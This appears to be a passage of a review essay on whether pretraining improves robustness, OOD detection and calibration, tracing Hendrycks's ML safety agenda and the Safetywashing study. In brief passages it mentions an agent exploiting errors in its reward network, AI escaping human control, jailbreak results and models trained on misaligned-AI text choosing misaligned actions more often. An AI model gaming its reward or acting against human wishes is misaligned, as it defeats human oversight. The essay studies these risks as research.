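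More varied pretraining data seemed to help, since RoBERTa usually did better than the larger BERT. The team pointed out that the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because GloVe learned from about 840 billion words and word pieces and BERT from about 3 billion. They suggested that self-supervised training might be part of the answer, citing their results on rotations. But word2vec and GloVe also learn from unlabelled text, so self-supervision alone doesn't distinguish them from BERT. A more likely difference is that BERT's pretraining teaches it to represent whole passages, while word2vec and GloVe provide only initial representations of single words.

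The experiments could not settle whether pretraining caused the robustness, because they did not include a Transformer trained from scratch. The older models differed from BERT in design as well as pretraining. On sentence similarity, for instance, the LSTMs processed the two sentences separately and then compared the results, while BERT read both together. The paper gives good evidence that pretrained Transformers are more robust than the older models, but weaker evidence that pretraining is the cause.

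### Noticing unfamiliar text

To test OOD detection, the team trained models to judge film reviews, then gave them text from five other sources, including newsgroup posts and picture captions. They used only the model's confidence to detect the unfamiliar text. At 95% recall, the mean false alarm rate was 92.2% for an LSTM using word2vec, little better than guessing, compared with 33.0% for BERT Base and 43.0% for RoBERTa. Some older models did worse than guessing, including a word-counting model that raised a false alarm on essentially every review when the unfamiliar text came from newsgroups.

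RoBERTa's higher false alarm rate fits poorly with the idea that more pretraining data makes a model more robust, but its AUROC was very slightly better, at 88.7% against 88.1%. The measures can disagree because the false alarm rate is taken at the cut-off that catches 95% of the unfamiliar text, including some of the examples about which the model is most confident. RoBERTa fell furthest behind BERT Base on picture captions, with a false alarm rate of 61% compared with 22%. It probably gave high confidence to a small share of the captions, which raised the cut-off so far that many ordinary reviews were flagged too. A false alarm rate of one third would be too high for most practical uses anyway.

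Later work suggests that pretrained models can detect unfamiliar text better than fine-tuning and confidence scores had shown. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) used pretrained language models without fine-tuning and measured how far a text's internal representation lay from those of familiar texts. Across eight pairs of datasets, this method detected changes of subject area or source almost perfectly, with a false positive rate of 0% in many cases, and did far better than fine-tuned models. This strengthens the 2020 claim about pretraining, but it also creates a practical problem, because people normally fine-tune a model to make it accurate at its task, and doing so may reduce its ability to detect unfamiliar text.

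### Flipped labels in text

The 2020 paper did not test wrong training labels. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, did so with ten of the same models, by flipping positive and negative labels in SST-2 and IMDb. They concluded that Transformers resist wrong labels less well than LSTMs. In their summary, flipping 30% of the labels reduces Transformer accuracy from 94.25% to 80.39%, and LSTM accuracy from 86.25% to 82.93%. But the Transformer figures combine RoBERTa's accuracy on clean labels with BERT Base's accuracy on flipped ones. Their results for individual models look different:

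| Model | No labels flipped (%) | 30% flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 94.85 | 88.65 |
| BERT Large | 93.65 | 87.97 |
| BERT Base | 91.36 | 80.39 |
| LSTM with word2vec | 86.25 | 82.93 |
| ConvNet with GloVe | 90.79 | 72.92 |
| ConvNet with word2vec | 89.52 | 72.78 |

The LSTM lost the least accuracy in this table, but RoBERTa with 30% wrong labels was more accurate than the LSTM with no wrong labels. The ConvNets lost far more accuracy than any Transformer. Only the BERT Base result fits the paper's conclusion well.

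Even these figures need caution, because they are each model's maximum accuracy. Another table in the paper gives RoBERTa only 69.75% with 30% of labels flipped, well below the LSTM. Since RoBERTa's two figures at that level of corruption differ by 19 points, the study can't support a firm ranking in either direction.

### Harder shifts, and the kinds that pretraining can fix

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argued that the text benchmarks of the time, including the 2020 benchmark, were too easy. They used a language model to measure how similar seven sentiment datasets were in meaning. SST-2's parent dataset and IMDb scored 84.62 out of 100, the third-highest similarity among 21 pairs, so training on one and testing on the other is not a severe test.

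They then trained T5-large, a pretrained Transformer, on Amazon reviews. It scored 90.94% on other Amazon reviews and 92.69% on IMDb, but only 47.38% on DynaSent, where guessing among three answers would score about 33%. Changing the dataset had a similarly large effect when the task was to judge logical relations between sentences. T5-large scored 89.40% on MNLI but 36.19% on ANLI, which people wrote to fool models. In the 2020 paper, BERT's score had changed by less than a point when it moved between kinds of MNLI text.

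DynaSent also contains sentences chosen or written to be difficult, so these results reflect deliberate difficulty as well as unfamiliarity. Yuan and colleagues didn't test models without pretraining, which might have done even worse. Their results therefore don't contradict the 2020 paper's comparison with older models, but they do undermine its description of pretrained Transformers as "moderately robust". GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had not been fine-tuned for the task, reached 77.18% on DynaSent with a few Amazon examples in its prompt, though it may have seen some of the test data during pretraining.

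Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) described a more basic limit in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*. They argued that pretraining helps with inputs unlike anything in the training data, but not with familiar inputs that expose a bias in it. An example of the first problem is a classifier trained on daytime photographs, which may fail at night because its training data included no night scenes. In the second, a classifier trained mostly on indoor cats and outdoor dogs may fail on an outdoor cat because it has learned to rely on the background.

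They proved this for logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose some feature is zero in every training example. Training then never changes its weight, which keeps whatever value it had at the start. If pretraining gave it a useful value, the model can cope when the feature finally appears. The weights that the training data do determine end up the same wherever they began. In general, gradient descent with a suitable step size leads to

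$$\hat{w} = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \text{proj}_{W_{\text{ref}}^{\perp}} w_{\text{init}}$$

where the first term depends only on the training data. The second is the part of the starting weights that lies in directions the training data never vary in, and it is the only part through which pretraining can matter.

Experiments on real networks, which are far more complicated, mostly followed the same pattern. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues tinted ImageNet pictures so that the colour revealed the class during training but not in the test, pretraining gave almost no protection. When the tint appeared only in the test, or the pictures were upside down, pretraining helped substantially. They measured the benefit by comparing each pretrained model's accuracy on the shifted test with that of models trained from scratch that were equally accurate on ordinary images, so it can't be explained by pretrained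 models being better overall. Some of the 55 pretrained models had a large advantage on sketches, but none had an advantage of more than 1.80 points on ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs that closely resembles the original.

This makes it less likely that pretraining stops a model from relying on shortcuts in its training data. The 2020 paper had named such shortcuts as one reason models fail on unfamiliar text. Changing the fine-tuning data may work better. In a collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, and models trained to recognise blond hair do badly on blond men. Fine-tuning a pretrained CLIP model on the whole collection barely helped. Fine-tuning it on just 64 pictures of women, half of them copies with only the hair colour changed, made it accurate and much less dependent on gender.

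## 2021 to 2026: the claims in the ML safety agenda and in larger models

In 2021 Hendrycks and three co-authors, from Google, OpenAI and Berkeley, set out a research agenda for making machine learning (ML) safe. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, divided the work into four problems:

- robustness: building models that withstand attackers and rare, extreme events
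- monitoring: detecting misuse, knowing when to trust a model's predictions, and finding abilities its builders did not expect
- alignment: giving models goals that reflect human values and are safe to pursue
- systemic safety: using ML against wider dangers that affect how people handle AI, such as cyberattacks

The measures from the three earlier papers belong to the first two problems. Adversarial accuracy and OOD generalization come under robustness, while OOD detection and calibration come under monitoring.

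The agenda cites both 2019 papers among its suggestions for resisting attacks. It gives the pretraining paper as an example of "repurposing existing real data", alongside Carmon and colleagues' work with unlabelled images. It gives the self-supervision paper as an example of "extracting more information from available data", and cites it again under anomaly detection. These are passing citations in a long list of ideas, and the 2020 paper on text is not in the references.

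The agenda also connects adversarial examples to alignment. Suppose a neural network scores how well an AI agent's actions match what people want, and the agent learns to raise its score. The agent may then find actions that the network scores highly by mistake, much as an attacker finds images that a classifier gets wrong. A scoring network that resists such inputs is safer to use as the agent's goal. In a later post, Hendrycks and a co-author explained that they had written the agenda for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk (threats to humanity's long-term future).

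### What the agenda left unsolved

The four researchers warned that massive datasets are "not enough to ensure robustness". Driving systems trained on internet data and petabytes of road data still failed in rare situations. Examples of such situations include a stop sign that is tilted or partly hidden, or one printed on a shirt, which a driver should ignore. The researchers asked for tests with changes large enough to cause big drops in accuracy. Several of the shifts in the 2020 text benchmark were too small to do so.

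Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted researchers to look beyond small pixel changes. A malware writer needs a program to get past the detector, but it doesn't have to resemble a harmless one. Someone trying to fool a copyright filter can rotate the picture. The attacks in both 2019 papers made only small pixel changes, so the results provide little evidence about such cases.

On monitoring, Hendrycks and colleagues noted that anomaly detectors for large images still could not reliably flag unseen kinds of random noise. They cited a 2018 paper, so this was not a test of pretraining. But better noise detection had accounted for most of the January 2019 improvement in anomaly detection on CIFAR-100, and two years later they still considered noise detection unsolved. They considered calibration harder on data unlike the training data, whereas the January 2019 paper had measured it on ordinary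 test images.

### Ten times more pretraining images

Hendrycks's group had already tested whether more pretraining data would help with a wider range of changes. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) compared a standard network, trained on the usual 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, with one pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million labelled images in 21,000 classes. The January 2019 comparison was instead between pretraining and starting from random values.

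| Test set | What is unusual about the images | Effect of more pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Artificial noise, blur, weather and compression | Large improvement |
| Real Blurry Images | Natural blur | Large improvement |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that fool a standard network | Improvement |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions | Almost none |
| DeepFashion Remixed | Size, viewpoint, zoom, or partly hidden clothes | No narrowing of the gap |

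On ImageNet-R, extra pretraining lowered the error rate from 63.9% to 62.8%. It also lowered the error rate on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes from 7.9% to 7.0%, so the gap between the two hardly changed. A larger network without the extra pretraining had an error rate of 58.7% on ImageNet-R. Training the original network on distorted copies of its own images, combining two distortion methods, lowered its error rate to 53.2%.

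Pretraining on a much larger dataset seemed to do far better. Another network's error on ImageNet-R fell from 57.5% to 24.2% after pretraining on about a billion Instagram pictures with hashtags as labels. But Instagram is full of drawings and other artwork, which ImageNet's collectors deliberately left out, so the renditions may have been familiar to this network. The improvement is still useful for recognising drawings, but it is weaker evidence that pretraining helps a model cope with something new.

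The clothing results show how an average can mislead about robustness. Extra pretraining raised the average score on unfamiliar images from 55.1 to 58.3, but it raised the score on familiar images by the same 3.2 points. Nearly half of the gain on unfamiliar images came from one of the eight tests, on clothes that nobody was wearing.

In a further test, on photographs of shop fronts, error rates roughly doubled when networks trained on North American shops classified French ones. The team could keep each copy of these images for only 30 days, so it tested only methods that alter the training images. None of these helped much, and the effect of pretraining on this test is unknown. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that no method they tried helped with every kind of change. This considerably qualifies the 2019 claim, because "robustness" turned out to cover several abilities that need not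 improve together.

### Does pretraining count as safety research?

Pretraining also makes models better at ordinary tasks, which complicates its place in a safety agenda. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use the term "capabilities externality" for a gain in general ability that is a side effect of safety research. They see both benefits and risks in such gains, since a more capable model can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage if someone misuses it or it escapes human control.

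Hendrycks and colleagues ask safety researchers to report a measure of the safety goal, such as AUROC or adversarial accuracy, and a measure of general ability, such as ImageNet accuracy. A method that raises only the safety measure improves the balance between the two. If both rise, the effect on overall safety is less clear.

Hendrycks and Mazeika cite their own 2019 papers as examples of capabilities work that also serves safety goals. One question in their questionnaire for researchers lists self-supervised learning among the general goals that suggest a capabilities externality. In another, they ask whether a project improves safety "along with, or as a consequence of" advances in capability. Answering yes to either counts against the project, though not decisively.

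This classification is surprising because the 2019 case rested on clean accuracy barely changing. Adversarial pretraining on CIFAR-10 did very well by the two-number test. The 2022 paper is probably classifying pretraining in general, not the particular experiments. Better pretraining makes models more accurate and easier to adapt to new tasks, even if clean accuracy on CIFAR has little room to rise.

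Unlike pretraining, adversarial training has no obvious capabilities externality, since it lowers clean accuracy and costs considerably more to run, as Hendrycks and Mazeika point out in a sample questionnaire. For the same reasons, most people who use image classifiers don't adopt it. Companies adopt pretraining without any persuasion because the capability gains that count as its externality also make their products better.

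Hendrycks and Mazeika also rated research problems by how neglected they were, and called the ratings rough estimates. Adversarial robustness and interpretable uncertainty, which includes calibration, got one point out of three, the lowest rating. Anomaly detection got two. By these ratings, two of the subjects of the 2019 papers were already among the less neglected problems.

### Which measures rise with capability

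Two years later, a team that included both men tried to settle such questions by measuring which safety benchmarks mostly reflect general ability (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). The title of their paper, *Safetywashing*, refers to presenting ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They combined each model's scores into a single capabilities score, giving more weight to the tests that best separated the models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' test results. For image models, they used ImageNet accuracy instead.

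Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and calculated how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. Ren's team treated anything below 40% as low. In the table, a positive figure means more capable models tended to score as safer. For calibration, the correlation is with accuracy on the same dataset.

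| Benchmark or measure | Language models | Image models |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI, questions written to fool older models | 81.5% | – |
| AdvGLUE, deliberately altered text | 65.5% | – |
| AdvGLUE++, a stronger version | 45.8% | – |
| Jailbreaks, three collections | −28.4% to −42.8% | – |
| ImageNet-A | – | 97.9% |
| PGD attacks on ImageNet | – | −41.8% |
| RMS calibration error | 20.1% | 15.2% |
| Brier score | 95.5% | 98.5% |

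A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model do something it was trained to refuse. The PGD attacks had the same 8/255 limit as those in the 2019 papers.

Two of the main measures in the 2019 papers, accuracy under PGD attacks and RMS calibration error, were therefore not proxies for general ability. This supports the papers' premise that clean accuracy misses something important. It also means that better models won't necessarily improve on these measures. The PGD result is narrower than it may seem, because all 63 image models in that comparison had already been adversarially trained.

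The 2024 correlation suggests that most of the weakness on ANLI shrinks as models become more capable, although T5-large's low score in Yuan and colleagues' tests had made the benchmark look like a severe test of robustness. Ren and colleagues did not include OOD detection, but Hendrycks and Mazeika had earlier found that ordinary image models detect anomalies better as their ImageNet accuracy rises, and that other methods can improve detection without raising accuracy much.

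The two calibration measures give opposite answers because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what turned out to be true. For a model's confidence in its chosen answer, it splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_C\big[(p_C-C)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_C\big[p_C(1-p_C)\big]$$

Here C is the model's confidence and p_C is the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. The first part is the square of the RMS calibration error. The second shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is zero, but the second part is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the weaker model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the stronger one. Anyone who used the Brier score to compare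 their calibration would wrongly conclude that the stronger model was better calibrated. The 2019 papers avoided this by using RMS calibration error.

Correlations of this kind depend on which models the researchers choose and how developers trained them. A reader raised this in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post summarising the study. The reader argued that more capable models tend to be newer and may have had more safety training, which could produce a correlation even if capability had no effect. A co-author replied that the correlations do not show causes and may change with new training methods, but defended them as a practical first step towards finding out which problems will persist as models grow.

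### Where safety effort should go

One objection to sorting safety gains by their source is that a gain is real whatever produced it. If pretraining makes a medical model's confidence more accurate, doctors can rely on the model more, and its improvement at other tasks makes no difference to the patient. Avoiding capabilities externalities could also rule out much of the most practical safety work. Unreliability is a major reason companies can't use AI for some tasks, so almost anything that makes AI more dependable also makes it more valuable.

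adamk and colleagues accept that capability can improve some safety properties. Their argument is about what safety researchers should do next. Developers already have strong reasons to build more capable models, so problems that capability solves will shrink without special effort. Safety researchers are better employed on the problems that remain. If AI systems begin to automate AI research, safety work may get only a small share of the available computing power, and it would be a mistake to spend that share on making models more intelligent.

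A model can become more dangerous overall even as it becomes more reliable. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models had more knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that could help someone cause mass harm. On a benchmark where a higher score means less of this knowledge, the correlations with capability ranged from −81% to −88%.

By the standard that Hendrycks and his colleagues later adopted, the 2019 experiments on adversarial pretraining were a better use of a safety researcher's time than those on ordinary pretraining. Developers would have used ordinary pretraining anyway for its other benefits, but someone interested only in clean accuracy would have had little reason to try adversarial pretraining.

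### Larger language models

Language models have become the most important test of these claims, because nearly all their general ability starts with self-supervised pretraining on huge amounts of text. If pretraining made models robust in general, the models with the most of it should be the hardest to jailbreak. Ren and colleagues tested chat models with human-written prompts and two automated methods, on requests covering 410 kinds of harmful behaviour, and found that more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak. Resistance to jailbreaks also correlated negatively with training compute, though more weakly, at between −9% and −23%.

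Part of this may be an illusion, since a weak model can pass a jailbreak test by being unable to carry out the harmful request. The models also date from 2024 or earlier and include Llama-3 70B, which is far behind the models of 2026. The study is good evidence that scale alone did not protect models at the time, but it can't show how well current models and their added safeguards resist attack.

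The calibration results also give little support to the idea that more pretraining is enough. Among base models, which have had only pretraining, the correlation between accuracy and good calibration was just 2.5%. Chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions and converse, were worse calibrated, with an RMS error 11.5% higher on average. Uppaal and colleagues had similarly found that fine-tuning weakened a pretrained model's ability to detect OOD inputs. The calibration test used multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show whether a model's confidence is reliable when it writes a long answer, which was a goal of the 2021 agenda.

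More recent work has tried changing what models learn during pretraining instead of relying on the scale of pretraining. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), adding safety measures at this stage shows promise for making models refuse harmful requests, resist jailbreaks and keep their safeguards after harmless fine-tuning. Earlier experiments had applied these measures from the start, and the paper examines whether that is the best time. Measures introduced too late may be superficial and easy for later training to remove, while those introduced too early may interfere with learning basic language.

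The content of the training text can also affect how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained models on more text about AI systems acting against human wishes. The models then chose the misaligned action in 51% of their answers to questions related to that text, up from 45%. The change is modest and concerns the models' inclinations more than their robustness. But together with the work on safety measures, it fits the 2019 finding that pretraining protected against attacks only when it included attacks.

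Hendrycks's and Mazeika's own work has shifted with the field. In 2019 they measured whether small pixel changes could make a classifier mistake one object for another. By 2024, in *Safetywashing*, they were measuring whether a chat model would keep refusing harmful requests under pressure, and how much knowledge it contained that could help someone build a weapon. The safeguards they discuss include training a model to refuse, making it unlearn dangerous knowledge, and "circuit breaking", which interrupts the internal activity that leads to a harmful answer. Developers can apply all of these after pretraining.
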